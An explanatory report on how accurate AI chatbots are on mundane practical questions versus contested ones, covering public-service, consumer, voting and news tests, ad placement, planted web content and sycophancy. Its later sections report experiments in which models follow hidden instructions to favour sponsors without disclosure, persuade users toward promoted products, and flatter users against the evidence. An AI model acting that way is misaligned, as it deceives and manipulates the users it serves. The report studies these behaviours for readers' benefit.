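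The audit has weaknesses. Multiple-choice questions are easier than the ones people usually ask, and when the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average. The BBC also tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, so some of the difference between chatbots may be due to permission rather than ability. The researchers sent every question from computers in the United States, which may have favoured English sources. But the BBC is easy to find online, so chatbots would probably do worse on stories from a local newspaper.

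### Which properties predict an error

No study has varied documentation, recency, subject and task on the same models, so ranking these factors involves some judgment. For questions of fact, documentation seems to be the best predictor of errors, if a fact counts as documented when the model has learned it from many pages or can find a page that states it. A lack of documentation explains why models did worse on people without a Wikipedia page and why chatbots struggled with Hindi news. It also explains most of the effect of recency, since only one or two pages may mention a crash that happened this morning.

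For requests such as counting the jars in a photograph, the kind of task predicts errors better than how well documented the subject is. The false-premise results also suggest that readers should check their own questions for mistakes, since a model may answer a mistaken question wrongly even when the relevant fact is well documented.

Subject is the weakest of the four predictors. The largest difference between subjects in WildHallucinations was between people and computing, and it disappeared for the model that abstained most. Some of the other differences between subjects may reflect how well documented the topics are. A list of people from real conversations includes many who are barely known, while a list of places consists mostly of countries, cities and parks described on thousands of pages.

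Subject labels are even less useful for telling whether a topic is contested. AuthenHallu's topic "Geography & World Affairs" includes questions about capital cities as well as the war in Ukraine. Its finance topic covers both tax and bitcoin, so it could include a question about a savings allowance and one about a cryptocurrency that somebody is trying to sell. The published examples from AA-Omniscience include a law question about which county a farm was in, from a 1963 Arkansas court case, and a health question about how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis. Hardly anyone has a reason to lie about either of these, even though law and health may sound like subjects on which people have reasons to mislead.

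Some questions about contested subjects also have answers that neither side is likely to dispute. One question in the news audit asked which city had hosted a round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Few subjects attract more propaganda than that war, but both sides would presumably have named the same city.

An average for a whole subject can therefore hide any relation between motive and error. Suppose a model gets 10% of health questions wrong, and a fifth of the questions are contested. It might be wrong on 2% of the contested questions and 12% of the mundane ones, or on 42% of the contested questions and 2% of the mundane ones. Checking by motive would work badly in the first case and well in the second, but the average is 10% in both. None of these five tests sorts its questions by who would gain from a false answer, so their results can't distinguish the two cases.

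## Accuracy on everyday practical questions and on contested ones

Tests of chatbots show no clear difference in accuracy between contested topics and mundane ones. Models often get practical details wrong, such as a deadline or who qualifies for a benefit. They now reject many well-known falsehoods when asked about them directly. But they often accept a falsehood that a question takes for granted, and they struggle with new falsehoods. Most researchers have tested only one kind of question, and they grade answers by different standards, so a comparison of contested and mundane topics usually relies on two very different tests.

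### Questions about public services

CitizenQuery-UK is a set of 22,066 questions about British public services from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research organisation, and its academic partners. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website. A language model then used each page to write questions that people in different circumstances might ask, along with expected answers. The questions cover subjects such as benefits, tax, childcare and immigration, and most are mundane in the sense that hardly anyone would gain from a false answer.

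A program splits each chatbot's reply into separate claims and checks them against the facts in the expected answer. If the reply makes C claims, S of them have support, and the expected answer contains K facts, then

precision P = S / C

recall R = S / K (or 1, if S is larger than K)

score = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A reply that covers everything expected and has support for 86% of its claims scores 0.92. These are the results for four of the 11 models.

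| Model | Average score | Median score | Questions it declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude but a lower average, because most of its answers were almost perfect and a minority were very bad. Its average and spread are close to those of a model that scored 0.95 on 85% of its answers and zero on the rest. Someone who tries the chatbot on a few questions about benefits will probably get excellent answers, and may stop checking before a bad one appears. Readers also got almost no warning from abstentions, since none of the 11 models declined more than 1.4% of the questions.

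An answer can score low without being false, because the marking program counts any claim the expected answer doesn't mention as unsupported. The models typically made between 5 and 17 more claims than the expected answer contained. The marking program was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the models tested. It scored 0.84, higher than ChatGPT 5.2, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers.

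Some of the errors were serious, though. The Open Data Institute reported that Llama 3.1 8B told someone they needed a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. They didn't, and following the advice would have cost them money and caused them worry. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, although both the right return and its due date depend on this. Looking for a motive wouldn't have helped anyone catch these errors.

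### Consumer questions

The consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions, including the one about a £25,000 ISA allowance, and its experts marked the answers. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Perplexity scored highest with 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%).

The experts marked more than accuracy, so the overall scores aren't accuracy rates. They also marked relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether a tool recommended seeing a professional. A tool could lose marks for an accurate answer that was vague or lacked a warning. The overall scores were also a poor guide to which tools would correct the mistake about ISAs. Laughlin reported that Meta AI, which came last, corrected the figure and suggested what to do with the extra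 £5,000. Perplexity did the same, and Gemini also corrected the figure.

Many of the mistakes involved a rule with an exception. ChatGPT wrongly wrote that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. Only travellers who need a visa must have insurance, and UK residents don't need a visa. Three tools didn't account for the fact that only some broadband companies have signed up to a voluntary code on speeds, and two of them wrote that customers could leave any contract without paying a penalty. The tools also tended to overlook differences in the rules between parts of the UK.

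All the tools in the Which? test suggested that passengers could get compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight only if the airline was at fault. But an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and may still owe money if it could reasonably have avoided the delay. Which?'s experts considered the answers too favourable to airlines. Airlines gain when passengers don't claim, so asking who benefits would have given a reader a reason to check this answer. The test therefore includes both errors that this question would flag and errors that it wouldn't, but 40 questions are too few to show which kind is more common.

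### Voting rules

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions that voters often type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the chatbots' October answers about how to vote stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. Some of these errors were fairly harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

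Error rates varied widely between chatbots. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the method because part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results from Claude's ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

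The dispute bears more on how much blame Claude deserves than on whether chatbots make such errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), Washington Post journalists had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county, and found frequent mistakes. For example, ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri when the state had none that year, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots also failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in.

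Chatbots have probably improved at answering election questions since 2024, when the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson tested five models. Fast Company reported that half of the answers were inaccurate. In 2026, States United's *AI and Elections* still described ChatGPT's and Google's answers to voters as incomplete and inconsistent, but noted that accuracy was improving. The figures depend heavily on what counts as a bad answer. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, a much broader category than false answers.

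Voting rules are hard to classify as mundane or contested. No one disputes the date of a registration deadline, but a campaign could gain if its opponents' supporters believed the wrong one. A reader suspicious of anything about elections might therefore check the deadline and catch the error. However, the errors look like ordinary ones. The AI Democracy Projects (2024), the group behind Angwin and Nelson's test, contrasted deliberate disinformation with the "hundreds of small mistakes" it had found, which it described as plausible guesses that nobody had verified. Schaul and Duncan often traced the mistakes in the voter guides to websites whose wrong information also seemed to come from AI. In those cases the chatbots were repeating falsehoods from other sources, but there may have been no motive behind the original falsehoods either.

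### Popular falsehoods, stated and assumed

Early language models were known for repeating popular misconceptions. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, presumably because they had learned the popular falsehoods better. TruthfulQA showed that a model could be least accurate where false claims were most common, but it wasn't really a test of motive, because many of these misconceptions had spread without anyone gaining from them.

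Models have since become much better at rejecting a well-known falsehood when someone asks whether it is true, but they do worse when the question assumes it. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, collected 216 false claims from real conversations with chatbots and from social media, and built a benchmark, ECHOMIST, from questions that contained them. For instance, someone who asks how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid radiation has assumed that the tower gives off harmful radiation. Other questions assumed that COVID-19 vaccines could change people's DNA or that energy drinks contained unhealthy amounts of cyanide.

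A reply got the lowest of five marks if it accepted the falsehood and built on it. Llama 3.1 70B did this in 57% of its replies, GPT-4 in 37.3% and o1, an early reasoning model, in 25.8%. All 15 models did much better when asked directly whether the claim was true. Missing knowledge can't explain the whole difference, because Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 81.8% of a set of multiple-choice questions about the claims. It must often have accepted a falsehood that it could identify.

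The models did particularly badly on falsehoods that first appeared in 2025, after most of the models had finished training. For most models, more than 70% of replies about these falsehoods fully accepted the false claim. In general, the lower a model's certainty about a claim, the worse it tended to do at challenging it. Answers about a new rumour may therefore be less reliable than answers about an old conspiracy theory.

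These models are old, but Sathyanathan and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also let many false assumptions pass. Models clearly accept false assumptions on mundane topics, such as the £25,000 ISA allowance, as well as contested claims that somebody is spreading. No one has compared the two kinds at equal difficulty.

### False claims that have just begun to spread

Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on claims its own reporters are checking. From February 2026, they wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and one of the Gemini models described an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Grok described a fake image of burning Jewish charity ambulances as showing a genuine arson attack.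 ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences.

Some of these mistakes would have helped people who wanted to spread a falsehood, but others helped nobody. When Full Fact asked about a fake image of a rally in Wigan against the political party Reform UK, one Gemini model described it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. A Gemini model also made the reverse of the usual error, dismissing real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. A chatbot's error on a contested topic can therefore be unrelated to the dispute.

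Of the 39 errors on Full Fact's list, 32 concern a picture or a video. Kelly and colleagues found that models are also prone to visual mistakes on easy tasks with no political content. OpenAI raised another possible explanation, objecting that the reporters' questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image and video files. A chatbot that couldn't open a link would have had to guess what the post showed.

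Google objected that Full Fact had used old Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Two of the three models were from an earlier generation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also made several of the errors. The total of 39 errors is not an error rate, which would also depend on how many claims the reporters asked about. The test shows that chatbots sometimes endorse a false claim while it is spreading, but it doesn't show that they do so more often than they get a benefit rule wrong.

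### Answers about news and politics

Journalists have rated chatbots' answers about current affairs less favorably than the ODI's program rated answers about public services. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. A third had serious problems with sources, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information.

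Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a worse result from Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% fell short on accuracy, bias or the choice of sources.

An answer that makes more claims is more likely to contain at least one error, so the gap between this 36% and the 13.9% for voting rules doesn't by itself show that chatbots are much less accurate on contested questions. Suppose each claim a chatbot makes has a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever the topic. A reply with five claims will contain an error about 5% of the time, and a reply with 30 claims about 26% of the time. Explaining when to register takes only a few claims, while describing the candidates'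 records may take dozens.

The markers' standards vary too. A journalist may count an unfair summary as a significant problem, but there isn't an unfair way to state a registration deadline. Comparing error rates from separate tests therefore gives very little evidence about whether contested topics cause more errors. Studies that cover both kinds of topic are more useful.

### Comparisons within one study

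Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closest to the comparison needed to test the claim about incentives. The charity's fact-checkers asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions, but they did present outdated information as current or fail to notice that a figure or policy had changed. Several also gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied to the whole UK.

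This pattern would make the incentive heuristic misleading, because the chatbots resisted the claims that people spread and failed on dull details. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since avoiding one famous falsehood is much easier than getting every figure right. A chatbot could reject a myth about asylum seekers and still give last year's rate of support. That error would be on a contested topic, even though nobody had a reason to spread the old figure.

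The questions were also too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if all 22 had been sensitive, finding no failures would be compatible with chatbots repeating the central falsehood on up to about 13% of such questions. Asking the same questions every day shows whether the answers are stable but doesn't add topics.

The midterms test points weakly in the same direction. Gardner reports that 13.9% of answers about voting rules were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.1% of answers overall contained a clear factual error. The full set included questions about candidates' policies, controversies and likely winners, which are more political than the rules for voting. However, an outdated answer might not count as a clear factual error, so the two figures may measure different things. Including misleading claims raises the overall figure to 10.9%, which makes the gap much smaller.

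The same test showed that contested questions change which sources chatbots use. When the questions reflected attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, and local news rose to 31%. Partisan outlets gained too, but supplied only 8.3%. This shift makes falsehoods with a motive behind them somewhat more likely to enter the answers, although a change in sources doesn't prove there were more errors.

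*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) found a small difference in the opposite direction. Experts in 15 countries marked eight free chatbots from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. The average mark was about 4.13 for social policy and welfare, such as healthcare systems, and 3.98 for corruption and disputed history, such as Argentina's military dictatorship. The chatbots' main weakness on the historical topics was balance, because they left out some of the people involved and some of the disagreements.

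A difference of 0.15 on a five-point scale is small, and a chatbot can lose marks for poor balance without saying anything false. The marks for factual accuracy alone don't follow how contested the topics were. Egypt had one of the highest marks, 4.38, for questions about its elections and about gay and transgender rights. Romania's was only about 3.8, for questions about its healthcare system and drug use. Dragomir and colleagues suggest that such differences come from how well each topic is documented, since human rights groups and journalists have written a great deal about persecution in Egypt. The chatbots probably did well on the National Health Service for the same reason.

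### Consistency and controversy

Another way to compare topics is by how much a model's answers vary. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They made each request 100 times, each time describing the user as a different invented American. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. The table gives results for some of the topics.

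| Topic | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| US housing costs | 0.821 |
| Government collection of personal information | 0.825 |
| Changes in abortion access | 0.839 |
| Causes of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict | 0.841 |
| Safety and effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines | 0.860 |
| Crime rates among illegal immigrants | 0.877 |
| US trade deficit | 0.925 |

Banyas and colleagues say at one point that answers were less stable on more sensitive or contested issues, and at another that consistency had no robust correlation with controversy. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the paper's scores fit the second better. Housing costs had the least consistent answers, while immigrant crime, one of the most partisan topics, had the second most consistent. Housing costs, the trade deficit, wealth inequality, monopolies and AI's effect on jobs have an average consistency score of 0.856,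 compared with 0.855 for the ten more divisive topics.

The low score for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict is also somewhat misleading, because it largely reflects two models made by Mistral. They scored far below the others on this topic and often returned an error or an empty reply. The other 23 models average about 0.865, slightly higher than the score for vaccines.

Banyas and colleagues explain the differences mainly by the sources available. US government agencies publish standard monthly figures for the trade deficit, so models tend to give the same ones. Housing costs vary by region, type of home and period, so a model has thousands of true facts to choose from. Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy, since a model could give every user different true facts about housing, or give everyone the same wrong trade figure. The researchers deliberately chose 15 topics of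 political interest, so even the least contested of them is quite different from a practical question about a tax deadline.

### Plain factual claims

Language models judged factual claims less accurately than opinions in a large test of automated fact-checking. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gathered 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged. They asked five models, all now old, whether each claim was true or false. GPT-4o correctly judged 65% of the claims worded as facts and 79% of those worded as opinions. The other four models were also less accurate on claims worded as facts, by 10 to 19 percentage points.

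Saju and colleagues suspect that the models were relying on tone and plausibility. An emotional or one-sided claim may sound false even to a model that knows nothing about the subject, while a neutral sentence containing a figure gives no such clue. Readers who judge by tone would have the same difficulty. Another possible explanation is that fact-checkers rated more of the opinions false, in which case a model that often answered "false" would do better on opinions without being any better at judging them.

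This finding is about how a claim is worded, which doesn't show who gains from it, since a company can state a false claim about its product as a plain fact. Every claim in the dataset had also drawn a fact-checker's attention, so few are mundane. The results by subject have the same limitations. GPT-3.5 was wrong about 37.1% of claims on the economy and environment but only 21.9% of those on health and pandemics. Many false health claims are lucrative, so this doesn't fit the idea that models are less accurate on claims with a motive behind them, but economic claims can have motives behind them too.

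### What the comparisons imply for the heuristic

None of these comparisons is strong enough to establish a pattern. Full Fact's benchmark and the midterms test suggest more trouble with practical details, the experts' marks suggest slightly more trouble with contested questions, and the consistency scores show no relation to controversy. The differences between chatbots are often larger than those between topics. Claude's error rate on voting questions was more than three times ChatGPT's, while the gap between the two kinds of topic in the 15-country study was a small fraction of a mark.

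Choosing which answers to check by looking for a motive beats random checking only if errors are more common on the suspected topics, and nobody has clearly shown that they are. But the lack of a clear pattern isn't evidence that the rates are equal. Some of these tests have too few questions to detect even a large difference, and the questions in the larger ones aren't sorted by who would gain from a false answer.

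The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that chatbots make many errors on topics where nobody has a motive to mislead, including errors about money and children that could do real harm. A reader who never checks answers on these topics will miss those errors, whatever the error rate on contested topics turns out to be.

### Whether developers' attention protects sensitive topics

Language models may plausibly make fewer errors on contested topics, because developers train them not to repeat well-known falsehoods. Developers know which falsehoods would embarrass them, because journalists, campaigners and politicians test chatbots on vaccines and elections and publicise the failures. But when a chatbot gets the rules for a maternity grant wrong, even the person who asked may never find out.

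The best evidence that this kind of training can work comes from ECHOMIST. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 with different post-training, which included questions with false premises. It identified and corrected over 12% more of the hidden falsehoods than Llama 3.1 did. The two models' post-training differs in other ways too, so the false-premise questions may not explain all of the improvement. Guo, Xu and Ritter also point out that these questions covered different subjects from those in their test. If a model learns to check assumptions in general, it might also detect that a £25,000 ISA allowance is wrong. Developers' work on sensitive falsehoods would then improve accuracy on mundane topics as well, and needn't create a gap between the two.

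Fact-checkers may give contested topics another advantage by publishing corrections that chatbots can find. A mistake about a charity's tax deadline that a chatbot makes in a private conversation gets no such correction. Full Fact repeated its questions after its articles came out. Of the 39 errors it listed, 33 came before publication and six after, and one of those six was a new mistake. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right the second time. Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, so the articles probably helped, though other news coverage and chance may also have contributed.

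This protection takes time to develop, and some people will ask before it does. That would explain why models can reject an old conspiracy theory but accept a new rumour. Contested topics may therefore include some of the safest questions and some of the riskiest, and an average for the whole topic would hide the difference.

Developers' caution may sometimes lead a model to give no answer rather than a more accurate one. In the consistency experiment, 67 of the 95 failed replies were about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and all 67 came from the two Mistral models. Banyas and colleagues think the company may have designed the models to avoid the topic, but say this needs further study. An empty reply doesn't mislead anyone, so it would reduce errors on a sensitive topic without making the answers the model does give more accurate.

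Elections are the clearest example of how attention to a topic doesn't guarantee accurate details. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) described the company's work on political bias and on helping Claude answer voters' questions, including when, where and how to vote. Schaul and Duncan note that Anthropic and OpenAI both promoted partnerships to give their chatbots reliable election information. Six months after Anthropic's update, Claude was still wrong or outdated on a third of the voting questions in the midterms test. Inactive safeguards may explain part of that figure, but the voter guides from both companies' chatbots contained significant errors.

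A developer can train a model to reject a particular myth about stolen elections, and that training will remain useful for years, but there are too many state voter registration deadlines to handle this way, and they change. Developers' efforts therefore probably protect models best against well-known falsehoods that don't change. To test this directly, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after post-training, on contested and everyday questions of similar difficulty, and see whether its accuracy improved more on the contested ones.

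## Commercial, political and approval-seeking influences on model answers

Some wrong or slanted answers do benefit somebody, and a reader who asks who gains may catch them. Advertisers can pay to appear in a conversation, and scammers or governments can put material online for chatbots to find. Developers can decide how a model answers on a particular subject, or train it on people's approval, which may teach it to agree with its users.

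It is harder to work out who gains from a chatbot's answer than from a web page. The heart-vitamin site had one owner, and a learner could find out who it was by following the shopping cart. A chatbot may combine a shop's sales copy, a government page and an independent review in one paragraph, all in the same tone, so the reader would have to ask who gains from each sentence.

### Ads next to the answer

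OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning $1 billion a year at their current rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, over 100,000 advertisers had used them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of countries with ads at 89. Google is also expanding ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions, according to Sood's *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (2026).

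So far, companies mostly keep ads separate from answers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the official documentation as of May 2026. ChatGPT and Copilot showed ads below the answer, and Google could put them above, below or, in some markets, within its AI Overviews. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads and paid product placements. Qiu and Mei found no company that documented selling space inside the text of an answer.

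OpenAI states that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, though outsiders can't easily check this. If the claim is accurate, judging sources by their incentives works here much as it does on a web page. Readers can see the advertiser and discount the ad, but the ad is no reason to doubt the answer above it, just as a holiday ad is no reason to doubt a web page about fever.

The separation is becoming less clear. In September, OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. The sponsor has a stake in everything the agent writes, and a user could forget that halfway through a long conversation. Ads can also reach a model through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines ads in the results these tools return, where the model reads the ad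 and its label but the person may see neither.

### Ads inside the answer

Experiments suggest that people would rarely notice if a chatbot promoted products in its own words. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers promoted a randomly chosen fifth of the books in different ways, then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that had been promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

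| How the sponsored books appeared | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

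Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of 80%. Most people missed the promotion because they noticed nothing suspicious, and they might have done quite well if they had known to look. But when the warning and labels disclosed the motive, more than half still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from the unlabelled version could have been due to chance.

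This may be more rational than it looks. The sponsored books were a random sample of the catalogue, so a participant who saw the label and still liked the book had no strong reason to reject it. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as other participants. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

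An earlier experiment also found that people often miss ads even when they are labelled. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Even with a disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. People rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than those without ads. Several participants asked the chatbot about its advertising instead of clicking on the disclosure, which was reasonable but meant relying on the source they doubted.

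Models also differ in how often they favour sponsors. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a choice between two flights, one from a sponsor and nearly twice as expensive. Hidden instructions suggested, but didn't require, that the model favour sponsors. Eighteen models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsor's flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% to poorer ones.

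The models rarely stated anything false about the flights. Some praised the sponsored flight or left out a price that would have made it look bad, and many didn't mention the sponsorship. In 98% of the cases where Claude 4.5 Opus recommended a sponsored flight, it didn't disclose the sponsorship. Scott Alexander described the same kind of selective slant in biased news channels. A reader might check every sentence, find no mistakes, and still pay twice as much as necessary.

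Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as how much an intervention changes the probability that a model recommends a product or a person chooses it. In the book experiment, a sponsored book had about a 20% chance of being picked at random, so persuasion added roughly 41 percentage points. An ordinary user can't do this subtraction because they don't see the answer they would have got if nobody had paid.

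Users who suspect a motive can take the simpler step of asking for the options side by side. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment with 12 models and tested short added requests, such as asking for a table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations to a forty-seventh of their previous rate in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Suspicion is useful here, even though the answer may contain no false statement, because it gives users a reason to ask for the comparison.

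In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the instructions, so the results don't show that any company does this. Most of the results also concern slanted recommendations, which aren't errors in the sense of false statements. If companies started selling influence over models' answers, many people could make worse purchases without any change in the models' measured accuracy.

### Content planted for models to find

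Scammers can influence a chatbot without access to the company that runs it. They copy a retailer's website, or revive the site of one that has closed, and wait for a chatbot's search to find it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some impersonated shops and others sold knock-offs.

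Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If all three chatbots answered the same number of questions, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop.

Readers know that shops want their money, so judging sources by their incentives does give them a reason to be careful here. But when a chatbot gives an address as a brand's official site, the obvious party with something to gain is the brand, which has every reason to give its own address correctly. Readers won't know to suspect a scammer unless they check who owns the site.

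Smaller brands seemed to be the most vulnerable, which fits research on how models detect falsehoods. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed false passages to 12 models, all now old, and asked whether each passage was misinformation. GPT-4o recognised at least 88% of every type of misinformation, while DeepSeek-V2.5 recognised only 26% of one type. Every model did worse when it didn't already know the relevant fact. A model has probably learned a famous sportswear company's address from thousands of pages, but it may know about a small shoemaker only from its search results.

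These scores need some caution because every passage in the test was false. A model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100%, even though it would be useless to someone looking for a shop. A language model wrote the passages, so they may not resemble what scammers put online.

Planting a false claim can be very easy when nobody else has written about the subject. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater. No published page contradicted the claim. This one joke shows that the method can work, but not how often people use it.

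Marketers also write pages to get their products into chatbots' answers, a practice they call generative engine optimisation. Qiu and Mei cite research showing that it can make chosen sources more visible in answers, and that sellers can win a larger share of AI shopping agents' purchases by changing their product descriptions. The claims on such a page may all be true, and a reader who follows the link may recognise it as sales copy. But the reader can't see which competing products the chatbot left out because their makers hadn't written pages for it.

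Governments have similar reasons to plant material, but researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in 33% of replies. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5% of replies from four chatbots repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed.

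Part of the gap comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already spreading, and worded some prompts as a believer or a propagandist might. Its 33% is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues also argue that chatbots draw on such sites because reliable sources haven't covered a claim, rather than because of successful manipulation.

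Planted falsehoods and invented birthdays may have much the same cause, which is that the model has little good material on the subject. A motive would then mainly determine which falsehood fills the gap. If so, a reader could catch both kinds of error by asking whether many independent pages would cover the subject, but looking for a motive could catch only the planted falsehoods.

### Answers that please the user

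Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them more than it should. It can come from post-training that rewards answers people rate highly, because people tend to prefer answers that support them. This reward favours particular content, namely whatever the user already believes, unlike the reward for guessing on accuracy tests.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in personal advice. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on who was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where voters had blamed the poster, the models said the poster was not in the wrong 51% of the time on average.

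The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

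Developers gain when users come back, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this commercial motive gives companies little reason to stop models from flattering users. But a reader would struggle to spot the flattery by asking who gains from a particular claim. When a chatbot tells a user they were right to skip their sister's wedding, the only person who wants the user to believe it is the user. Shoppers learn to discount compliments from sales staff because they know the staff want to make a sale, but a chatbot with nothing to sell gives no such warning.

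Users also can't identify sycophancy by topic, because a model could answer the same question about a pension or a vaccine differently depending on what the user seems to think. A better test is to ask the question again from the opposite side. Someone who has argued with a flatmate could describe the dispute as the flatmate would and see whether the chatbot changes its verdict.

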